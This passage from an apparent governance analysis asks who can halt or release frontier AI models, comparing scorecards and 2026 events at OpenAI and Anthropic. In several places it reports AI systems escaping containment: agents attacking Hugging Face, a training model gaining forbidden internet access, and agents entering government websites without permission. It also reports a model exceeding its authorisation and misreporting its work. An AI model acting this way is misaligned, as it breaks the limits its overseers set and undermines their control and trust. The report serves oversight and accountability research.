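SaferAI's scores are easier to trace. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils. When the company replaced their names with the vague phrase, SaferAI lowered the company's score for advising and challenging management. Google DeepMind also received only 10 per cent for describing its governance to outsiders, but at least 50 per cent for having a procedure for go/no-go decisions. Its overall governance score was 12 per cent, which added 3 points to its total of 20.

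Failing to name the decision-maker therefore lowered some scores but had little effect on another. Analysts can tell whether a company identifies its decision-maker from the individual entries, but not from the total score.

### How many companies get credit for halt authority?

Five of SaferAI's criteria come closest to asking who can stop a model:

| Criterion | Companies scoring at least 50% |
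|---|---|
| A procedure for go/no-go decisions | 10 of 12 |
| A policy of halting development if safeguards fall short | 4 (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI) |
| People who challenge management's decisions | 3 (G42, NVIDIA, OpenAI) |
| Oversight by a board risk committee | 2 (Naver, OpenAI) |
| An executive risk officer | 1 (Anthropic) |

No company scored above 50 per cent on halting development in SaferAI's ratings, and the four that scored 50 per cent had made very different commitments. OpenAI and xAI both received that score, but OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development at the Critical threshold, while xAI's only permits the company to shut down a system already in use. An authority map should list these powers in separate rows.

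A company's total score also changes very little when it drops an important promise. If the halt criterion had average weight, losing all credit for it after withdrawing its promise to pause would lower Anthropic's 34% score by less than one percentage point.

The AI Safety Index has a Governance and Accountability domain, but three of its four indicators cover whistleblowing and the fourth covers the company's legal structure, so Anthropic's B in that domain is not a grade for halt authority. The evidence on who decides is in the Safety Frameworks domain, where risk governance is one of four indicators. That evidence identifies who decides on releases at three of the nine companies (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI). Google DeepMind and xAI have frameworks that don't name anyone, and the other four companies have no framework.

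These sheets can be more useful than the grades. The one on Anthropic cites version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, which makes the chief executive responsible for the "ultimate determination" on plans for development and deployment. The policy is stronger evidence of formal authority than Dario Amodei's remark about extending the November delay.

The policy makes an important exception when a major reason for going ahead is the argument that Anthropic's own models add little risk because competitors' models are already dangerous. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. This gives the trust something close to a veto, though the institute found it unclear whether the trust has one in any other situation.

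Analysts should still check the sheets against the originals. The sheet on OpenAI lists the power to reverse decisions as belonging to the Safety and Security Committee, but the framework it cites gives that power to the full board. The institute used xAI's August 2025 framework, although the company had a newer one dated 30 December. Z.ai's entries on advice and oversight are marked "not applicable", although the company has described an ethics committee that reviews model development in advance.

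### Why Google DeepMind and Meta change places

SaferAI scores Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, at 21 per cent to 20. The Future of Life Institute scores Google DeepMind well above Meta, at 2.01 to 1.32. AI Lab Watch, an older scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that SaferAI looks only at written commitments, whereas the other two scorecards also count things like safety research. We can check this against the institute's Safety Frameworks domain, which uses SaferAI's indicators. The gap almost disappears there, with a C for Google DeepMind and a C- for Meta.

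The small gap that remains is hard to explain by differences in when the evidence was collected. The institute's reviewers saw Meta's newer framework, which names the executives who decide on releases, while SaferAI scored an older one that mentions only a leadership team. On this point, Meta should have done better with the institute. But the newer framework also has a weaker promise to stop development, and the reviewers criticised both companies for retreating from such promises. The rest of the difference probably comes from how the graders weighed these changes.

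The scorecards are also not fully independent of one another. SaferAI gave the institute the indicators and the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings, and the institute used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. When two of these scorecards agree about a company, their agreement doesn't amount to two separate findings.

### Do high scores show that anyone can halt a model?

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, adds a page to its framework giving a new chief risk officer the power to halt any training run. Its score would rise even if Alice, the chief executive, dismissed the first officer who used that power. A rival whose head of safety had already halted three runs would get no credit for this if its framework didn't mention her.

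SaferAI accepts most of this. It acknowledges that it may underrate companies with strong but unpublished controls and overrate those that break their promises, and that it checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. It argues that companies ought to publish these practices, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a good reason to use the scores as a measure of public accountability, but not of effective authority.

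The Future of Life Institute likewise concedes that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it must assume official reports are truthful. It tried to choose indicators for which public evidence shows meaningful differences between companies. That is sensible, but it favours powers that companies have written down over powers that staff exercise without a written rule.

Companies can also tailor their frameworks to a scorecard's criteria. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third overall and second on governance, with 38 per cent, and was the only company to get more than 25 per cent for a management risk committee. A company that gets help from its future grader is more likely to include what the grader looks for, though G42's commitments may be genuine.

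*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. Its researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

### Graders and questionnaires

Neither governance scorecard reports how closely its graders agreed before they combined or discussed their scores. At SaferAI, one researcher scored the governance criteria, two others reviewed the scores, and the team then resolved most of their disagreements. This makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how a separate team would have scored the same text.

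The institute's averages can hide disagreement among its experts. An A, a C and an F average to the same grade as three Cs. The experts disagreed about companies that publish very little. Some found hardly anything to grade, while others gave weight to the absence of reported whistleblowing incidents.

Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, and they took the top five places. Answering is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If all ten counted equally, full credit for answering would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score (4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6). That would have lifted Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai, which scored 0.01 higher, or raised xAI's grade above an F, but it would still have left xAI well below Meta.

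Answering can also help a company's score indirectly. Google DeepMind used the questionnaire to share its internal whistleblowing policy, which gave reviewers something to grade. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to answer, which would produce the same ranking even if the scoring were fair. When the institute released its previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called the participation of five companies a win for transparency because it gave the public critical new information. That is a good reason to ask companies questions, but the institute could ask them without giving credit for replying.

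Mistral, which didn't answer and came last, objected that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The company lets people download and modify its models. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

Mistral reasonably objects to indicators that assume a developer can monitor or withdraw its model after release. But releasing weights is irreversible, so who approves a release matters even more for Mistral than for its competitors with closed models.

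## Do the maps match what happened when models were delayed, halted or released?

Scorecards grade companies' written policies. When a company stops a training run or withholds a model, analysts have a chance to see whether it follows those policies. OpenAI had several such cases between July and October 2026. In most of them, the events are consistent with its written chain of control, but they are also consistent with several other chains, because OpenAI rarely names the person who decided.

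An event tests a map only if it could have contradicted the map. OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive "all final decisions", so any delay fits the framework unless someone reports that Sam Altman wanted a different outcome. "Cannot tell" is therefore the most common verdict below.

### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

The first pause of the summer was small. OpenAI paused access to a model trained for very long tasks after staff tried it out and it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July. Carlucci and colleagues had looked for a named holder of this power, to pause a use that the company has already authorised, and found none. They were right about the documents, but the pause shows that someone at OpenAI could do this.

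Much bigger pauses followed the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The public learned of that pause on 18 August, after it had ended.

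The cause of these pauses determines which written rule they test. The 2025 framework requires a halt when a model becomes too capable, but not after a security incident. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. If the incident was the main cause, someone stopped expensive work that no published rule required them to stop, and the framework is a poor guide to who made that decision.

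Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters on the pauses. Business Today quoted Amelia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, on how long the work would stop. Altman presented the measures as keeping an old promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios. None of these statements identifies who made the decision.

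The pauses do show that whoever decided on them could place real burdens on research teams. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. But nobody has reported that a senior researcher opposed the pauses and was overruled, so they don't show whether the decision would have held against opposition.

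The job-by-job restarts also show a weakness in the maps, which usually have one row for permission to restart. In July and August OpenAI must have given that permission many times, probably through people who understood the security of a particular research environment but had no say over company strategy. An analyst looking for one powerful person who approved the restart could miss all of them.

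### Did Astra trigger the order to "halt further development"?

On 7 August, only a few days after the decisive test results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

This was only a partial halt. Some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements and could continue, while many other jobs stayed paused until engineers moved them into more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which *Path to Astra* says was for future versions of the model, stayed on hold until 28 August.

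Fortune's 18 August report made the framework sound more decisive than this. It said OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, and that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that point. OpenAI's post that day said only that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The formal finding came on 1 September.

The difference of two weeks affects the verdict. An analyst who followed Fortune would conclude that OpenAI had found Astra to be Critical, kept parts of its development going anyway, and restarted the big run ten days later. By OpenAI's dates, the company stopped some work before the framework obliged it to stop anything:

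| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses some Astra work |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause; the largest run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and declares its safeguards good enough for release |

On a literal reading, OpenAI's framework required a halt from 1 September. OpenAI announced the same day that the safeguards were sufficient, so this requirement, the strongest in the framework, never caused a halt by itself.

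One explanation is that OpenAI was being careful. It writes that it spent August gathering more evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of its ability to exploit known software flaws, but staff worried that it had seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. OpenAI also restarted the large run only after its new requirements were in place, whereas the framework's clause requires it only to specify adequate safeguards.

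A less charitable explanation is that a late finding was convenient for OpenAI, because it could choose which work to pause while Astra was only possibly Critical. The 2023 framework would have given the company less choice, because its restriction also applied to models that OpenAI forecast would become Critical.

The careful explanation fits the details better, since the extra tests had an obvious technical purpose. But under either explanation, it is unclear who decided when the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is supposed to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, would reach its finding. If its members waited until they had enough evidence, the process worked as written, but if executives chose the timing, the SAG has less control over findings than the framework suggests. Minutes showing when the SAG first considered Astra would help distinguish these possibilities.

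In practice, OpenAI seems to have followed another of its rules. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), models at the Critical level need adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. Stopping only the jobs that lack safeguards is a reasonable way to apply that rule, but it is not what most people would understand by "halt further development".

The US government probably did not make the decision to delay the release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan, and an official who wanted credit for the delay would be unlikely to have used the word "voluntarily".

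### Who cleared Astra for release?

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already said in early August that it would eventually release Astra. The statement left room for a long delay, but it suggests that the company's leaders were thinking about when to launch, not whether to.

On paper, the SAG advises, the chief executive decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the release. *Path to Astra* says the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That is the framework's exact standard, which suggests that somebody followed the procedure, but the post mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC. Glaese and Saachi Jain, who oversees safety at OpenAI, spoke to reporters that day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Neither is quoted on who approved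 the release.

Press statements that the SSC cleared Astra therefore need support from other sources, and the available evidence is only about the committee's general role. Fortune (2025) noted that the committee can halt releases, and OpenAI announced in September 2024 that company leaders would brief it on safety tests for major releases.

An analyst can reasonably infer from this that the SSC heard about Astra and didn't stop it. Saying the committee "cleared" Astra would imply that it approved the release. If the committee can block a release but doesn't have to approve it, a launch can go ahead when the committee does nothing. But if the unpublished contract on its "effective approval right" covers releases, Astra would have needed the committee's approval.

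Paul Christiano's appointment to the committee doesn't show whether it reviewed Astra. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported the appointment on 9 September, eight days after OpenAI had declared the safeguards sufficient, so he can't have taken part in an earlier review as a member. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement described the committee as governing safety practices "across all of OpenAI" and didn't mention Astra.

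OpenAI disclosed more about an earlier release. In the 2024 announcement, it wrote that the SSC and the board had reviewed the safety assessment for the release of o1, its first reasoning model. A similar statement about Astra would have shown that a review took place, but not that the committee could have prevailed in a disagreement over the release.

### A run that should have stopped sooner

The clearest contradiction between the documents and events came on 20 September. During training, an internal research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped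 it by hand.

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule for serious security alerts. If the alert went out at minute 15, the teams should have paused the run by about minute 45 unless they could prove the alert was false. They stopped it at about minute 168, roughly two hours late.

The employee had seen the alert, so ignorance of the problem doesn't explain the delay. Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, adds that it was unclear whether staff were supposed to stop the run manually. The safety, security and research teams had something close to halt authority on paper, but at least one person on duty apparently didn't know whether to use it.

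The 30-minute rule covers only likely violations of a "critical security boundary". A model getting out of a restricted environment would presumably count, but neither account gives the alert's official classification, so the map could still be right.

Control Room, which OpenAI described in November, addresses part of this failure, but it can't help someone who isn't sure whether to give the order.

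OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI discloses a dangerous loss of control over a model"). The Insider reports that work restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. If both are right, the pause began on the day of the incident or very soon after, several days before the company announced it.

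The training run at fault never restarted. OpenAI planned a new one with further changes to the model's alignment, TechSpot reported. Abandoning a run is the most severe way to halt it, because the company loses the work as well as the time. Whoever abandoned this one had considerable effective authority, or faced no opposition. The same is true of whoever was "confident" enough to restart the other work after 11 days. OpenAI's statement uses "we" for both decisions, so it doesn't provide the names a map needs.

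### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. CBS News described this as a decision not to release the model, while Beaumont called it a delay. The difference matters for a map because more people can usually postpone a launch than cancel one.

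Beaumont attributes the decision to concerns "voiced by its researchers". That fits the written procedure, in which staff report a problem and the chief executive refuses the release. It would also fit if the question never reached him. Somebody has to propose a launch, so if Jain's staff considered the model unready and never sent a Safeguards Report to the SAG, they stopped the release without anyone refusing it. The people with the least formal authority would then have had the most effect, and the framework's sentence about go/no-go decisions would never have been applied.

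Safety may not have been the only reason for holding the model back. Jain described a trade-off between keeping the model within its limits and "avoiding laziness", and said it had improved on laziness. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then describes its work badly, so a company with purely commercial motives might also have held it back. The timing added pressure too, because OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

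On the other hand, Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's annual developer conference that same Tuesday, a natural occasion to show off a new model. By holding it back, the company probably gave up some publicity. In a November post, OpenAI cited the decision as an example of how it manages risk. It wrote that the SSC oversees its safety determinations, but didn't attribute this one to the committee.

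### Anthropic's reversal between August and November

Anthropic is a useful comparison because its policy makes the chief executive responsible for the final decision. In August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but in November it delayed pretraining its next model.

Dario Amodei's remark that the company would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied only weakly supports the map. Specific evidence could contradict the map, such as a director testifying that Amodei opposed the delay, or the company starting pretraining in January over his objection.

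The reversal also shows why an absence of halts is hard to interpret. In August, an outsider might have concluded that nobody at Anthropic was willing or able to stop training. By December that conclusion looked wrong, although the policy and the chief executive had not changed.

### Two older launches

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's Preparedness team had squeezed its tests into about a week to meet a launch date set by company leaders. One person told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

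The GPT-4o release supports the framework's account of who decides on releases, since leaders chose the date and the model came out on it. It is less reassuring about whether the tests could have changed the result. No public evidence shows that the team found a disqualifying danger in the model and that leaders ignored it, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if the team had found one.

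The other case, a Bing trial in India, contradicts the written approval chain more directly. Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 there without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up jointly to approve major releases. Microsoft first denied this but later acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version without the board's prior review.

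Kokotajlo's second-hand claim was correct despite the denial. The case shows that a joint board can control a release only if both partners bring their plans to it. A map based on the board's rules would have left out whoever at Microsoft could start a trial without telling the board.

### Can a veto matter if nobody uses it?

Suppose the safety committee at Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, reviews twenty launches and refuses none. This could mean that Ruth, who chairs it, approves whatever she is given, or that Alice, the chief executive, knows what Ruth would refuse and never proposes it.

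In *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), the Harvard political scientist Carl Friedrich called this second kind of influence the rule of anticipated reactions. People who can be overruled adjust their plans to what they expect the other side to accept. This leaves no record of a refusal, so anyone who counts refusals will miss it.

A small calculation shows how badly counting can mislead. Say that extra safeguards would take Larkfield *k* weeks, that a refusal would cost *L* weeks, and that Ruth's committee would refuse a launch without the safeguards with probability *q*. If Alice knows *q* and cares only about avoiding delay, she adds the safeguards in advance whenever

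*k* < *q* × *L*

Suppose the safeguards take two weeks and a refusal delays the launch by eight. Alice then adds the safeguards if *q*, the chance that the committee refuses a launch without them, is above 25 per cent. A committee that would refuse nine times out of ten never has to, because Alice always adds them. A committee that would never refuse also has no refusals, but Alice always skips the safeguards. If *q* is 20 per cent, she skips them and the committee refuses one launch in five, so the committee with the most refusals of the three is a fairly weak one.

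Real managers are less certain of what a committee will do, so even a strong committee should occasionally refuse something. If a committee has refused nothing in many years, that is grounds for only slight suspicion.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified that nobody resisted the delays it requested. His testimony is ambiguous in the same way. Managers may have agreed because they expected to lose a dispute, or because the committee requested only delays they could easily accept.

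To tell a strong committee from a compliant one, an observer would need a case where managers wanted to launch on a particular date, the committee opposed it, and a delay would hurt the company, for instance because a competitor was about to release something similar. The committee was strong on that occasion if the launch waited, and compliant if the managers launched anyway and no director did anything about it. Minutes recording the managers' objection would be enough evidence, even if the reason for the delay stayed private.

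When people change a plan because they expect someone to object, that can leave evidence too. A draft launch plan might gain a safeguard shortly before the committee meets, with a note that Ruth will never accept the plan otherwise. The GPT-4o party is the opposite case. If the account is accurate, its planners expected the review to let the model through, and they knew the reviewers far better than any outsider did.

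In the table below, the verdicts apply to the written chain of authority, and not to whether the company made a good decision.

| Case | What the documents predicted | Named as deciding | Who announced or explained it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses internal access to a long-task model, July 2026 | No named holder of this power | Nobody | OpenAI | Cannot tell who decided, but the power exists |
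| OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack | No halt rule for security incidents | Nobody | Altman, Pachocki, Glaese | Cannot tell |
| Partial pause of Astra, August 2026 | SAG makes the finding, chief executive decides by implication; full halt if Critical | Nobody | OpenAI | Cannot tell; the formal finding came later |
| Restart of the largest run, 28 August | No named holder of this power | Nobody | OpenAI | Cannot tell |
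| Release of Astra, September 2026 | SAG advises, chief executive decides, SSC can stop it | Nobody | Glaese, Jain | Cannot tell; no direct evidence that the SSC cleared it |
| Delayed stop of a training run, 20 September | Three teams pause within 30 minutes | Nobody | OpenAI | Contradicts |
| Training pause of 11 days, September 2026 | Chief executive, by implication | Nobody | OpenAI | Cannot tell |
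| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September 2026 | SAG advises, chief executive decides, SSC can stop it | Nobody; researchers raised the concerns | Jain | Cannot tell |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Chief executive | Amodei, by implication | Amodei | Supports, weakly |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4o, May 2024 | SAG advises, chief executive decides | Company leaders, who set the date | OpenAI | Supports on who decides; cannot tell whether tests could have stopped it |
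| Microsoft's Bing trial in India | Joint safety board approves first | Nobody | Kokotajlo, then Microsoft | Contradicts |

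## In which direction does secrecy distort the maps?

Outsiders don't know who ordered most of OpenAI's halts in 2026, largely because the public accounts come from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in September that his company's disclosures have a similar limit. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

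What becomes public also depends on lawyers, who ask witnesses about the matters in dispute; leakers, who pass on what suits them; and reporters, who print what they think readers will care about. The public record is therefore a biased sample of companies' decisions. Analysts can partly correct for the bias if they can work out its direction.

### Five biases in the record

Maps based on documents make formal bodies look too strong and informal influence too weak. A company that wants to satisfy a regulator or raise its score on a safety scorecard writes down what its committees may do. But at Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, nobody has written down that Peter, the head of research, never launches anything that one respected colleague dislikes. To correct for this bias, analysts can mark a committee's effective authority as "unknown" until they find a decision it changed. Before mentioning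 any committee, they can also ask former staff to say whose objection would have stopped them.

Secrecy is likely to make maps overstate the power of boards, because charters and prospectuses describe directors' powers, while the people who run the computing cluster are less well documented. Not For Private Gain lists decisions that OpenAI employees made around the Hugging Face attack: how to test a model of unknown capability, whether and how to supervise it, what to do about models coordinating to escape, and how quickly to resume. The public knows who OpenAI's directors are but not who those employees were. Carlucci and colleagues found that even the software that restricts AI agents is better documented than the people who set its rules. Analysts should start from the training job, ask who could have ended it at the time, and leave a visible blank if no source identifies that person.

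Lawsuits and crises expose some companies far more than others. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This scrutiny adds detail to OpenAI's map, but it also makes the company look worse than less scrutinized competitors, which may have had more incidents or fewer. Analysts comparing companies should use only the kinds of evidence available for all of them, and use court testimony only in the map of the company it concerns.

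Companies announce halts that make them look careful, but they have good reason to keep quiet about launches that went ahead over an objection. Suppose Larkfield's safety committee objects to 20 launches, winning ten times and losing ten times. If 60 per cent of its wins and 10 per cent of its losses become public, outsiders see six wins and one loss, and conclude that it wins 86 per cent of the time. Dividing each count by the chance that such a case becomes public (6 ÷ 0.6 and 1 ÷ 0.1) recovers the ten wins and ten losses. Survey statisticians make a similar correction, but they usually know the chances because they designed the survey, whereas analysts of AI companies have to guess them.

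Maps also go out of date when people leave or change jobs. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, originally included five staff members. By April 2025 only two of the five still had the same or similar jobs at the company, Obsolete reported. The head of OpenAI's Preparedness team changed twice in that period. OpenAI announced neither change, and the second became known through a LinkedIn post. An old map makes authority look more stable than it is, and may credit an office with influence that belonged to someone who has left. A row that names a person should expire after about a year unless a newer source confirms it. By that rule, an analyst in December 2026 could no longer rely on the April 2025 statement that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the Safety Advisory Group.

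### Ten launches without a public block

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Larkfield's safety committee can really block a launch. An effective committee would block 10 per cent of proposed launches, and 30 per cent of those blocks would become public. A powerless committee would never block anything. Larkfield then proposes ten launches, and outsiders hear of no block.

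For each proposal, an effective committee produces a public block with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The chance that it produces none in ten proposals is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. For a powerless committee the chance is 1. Since the analyst started at even odds,

P(effective | no public block) = 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 1) ≈ 0.42

The estimate falls only from 50 to about 42 per cent. If every block became public, the chance of hearing about no blocks would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the estimate would fall to about 26 per cent (0.35 ÷ 1.35). If only 30 per cent of blocks become public, the estimate falls that low only after about 35 proposals without a public block.

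The result also depends on how often an effective committee would block a proposal. If managers seldom propose what Ruth would refuse, she might block 2 per cent of proposals instead of 10. Ten proposals without a public block would then lower the estimate to about 48 per cent, or to about 45 per cent if every block becomes public. Publishing every block would therefore reveal little about a committee that managers take seriously.

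The 30 per cent is the least certain number in the calculation, because measuring it would require counting the blocks that stayed secret.

### When the hidden cases are different

The statistician Donald Rubin explained in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when analysts can safely ignore the reason that data are missing. Call the visible data *Y*(obs), the hidden data *Y*(mis), and the pattern of what is visible and what is hidden *R*. The data are missing at random if

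P(*R* | *Y*(obs), *Y*(mis)) = P(*R* | *Y*(obs))

In other words, once the analyst has taken the visible data into account, the hidden values have no further effect on what stays hidden.

For example, reporters might cover companies in San Francisco more closely than companies in Shanghai. If, within each city, a committee's defeats are as likely to become public as its victories, the outcomes are missing at random. An analyst can then compare committees within one city, or give more weight to the few reports from Shanghai.

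Evidence about halts is probably what statisticians call "missing not at random". If a company hides a defeat because it is a defeat, the hidden cases differ from the visible ones even among companies of the same size in the same city. An analyst can't tell from the visible data alone whether data are missing in this way. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because a hundred press releases about halts would have the same bias as ten.

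Employees' fear of speaking can limit what the public learns, just as a press office can. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026, wrote that his former colleagues "are afraid to speak". OpenAI disputes his account of the firings. If he is right about his colleagues, they will probably say the least about the most sensitive decisions, just as former employees did under restrictive departure agreements.

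An analyst can give a range for the success rate even without knowing how likely each outcome is to become public, an approach that the economist Charles Manski set out in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989). Suppose outsiders know that Larkfield's committee made 20 objections, of which six succeeded and one failed, but don't know how the other 13 ended. The true success rate must be between 30 per cent (6 of 20) and 95 per cent (19 of 20). Outsiders need the total number of objections to calculate even this wide range, and a company could publish that total without revealing any technical secrets.

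A company's silence is some evidence that its committee is weak, but it's far from conclusive. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gives a reason to assume the worst about silent companies if they could prove good news without any downside. The company with the strongest committee would do so, outsiders would then think less of the others, and the company with the next strongest committee would have a reason to speak too. This would continue until only the weakest was silent. But disclosure does have downsides for AI companies, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company has any proof to offer.

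### What secrecy protects

Some reasons for secrecy are good. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. If an attacker knew that Tom, the engineer on duty at Larkfield, could restart a run, they would know whose password to steal. Joan, who runs the safety tests, might receive threats if the public learned that her results had halted a popular product. Publishing job titles instead of names would reduce both dangers, though at a small company a title may be enough to identify someone.

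Publicity can also make advice less candid. Joan might write Ruth a blunt memo only if she expects it to stay private. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument for presidential advisers in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), but still ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes.

Central banking provides some evidence. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a delay of five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members voiced less disagreement afterwards. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity, but they found that inexperienced members came better prepared and that the overall effect seemed positive. These findings are a reason to be careful about publishing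 what was said in a meeting, but a much weaker reason to hide who may decide or how often a committee was overruled.

The main argument for disclosure is that outsiders can't tell a good reason for secrecy from an excuse. In Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the negotiations over outside evaluation said information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

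Companies can take a middle course by showing sensitive evidence to an auditor, who publishes conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of an Anthropic risk report that relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR tried to mark each of its conclusions that drew on such evidence, so readers could see which ones they had to take on trust.

### What the embedded evaluators can see and publish

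In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their job would include reporting incidents and checking that the company follows its safety practices. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

Both companies then sought strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They were still seeking it on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

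Anthropic's programme has started. The company announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's start date was still unknown when the Russian site The Geek reported on the agreement that month.

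METR's arrangement at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI show how far the terms differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
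| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings, but can require narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Challenge to redactions | METR can object publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

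The METR team works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

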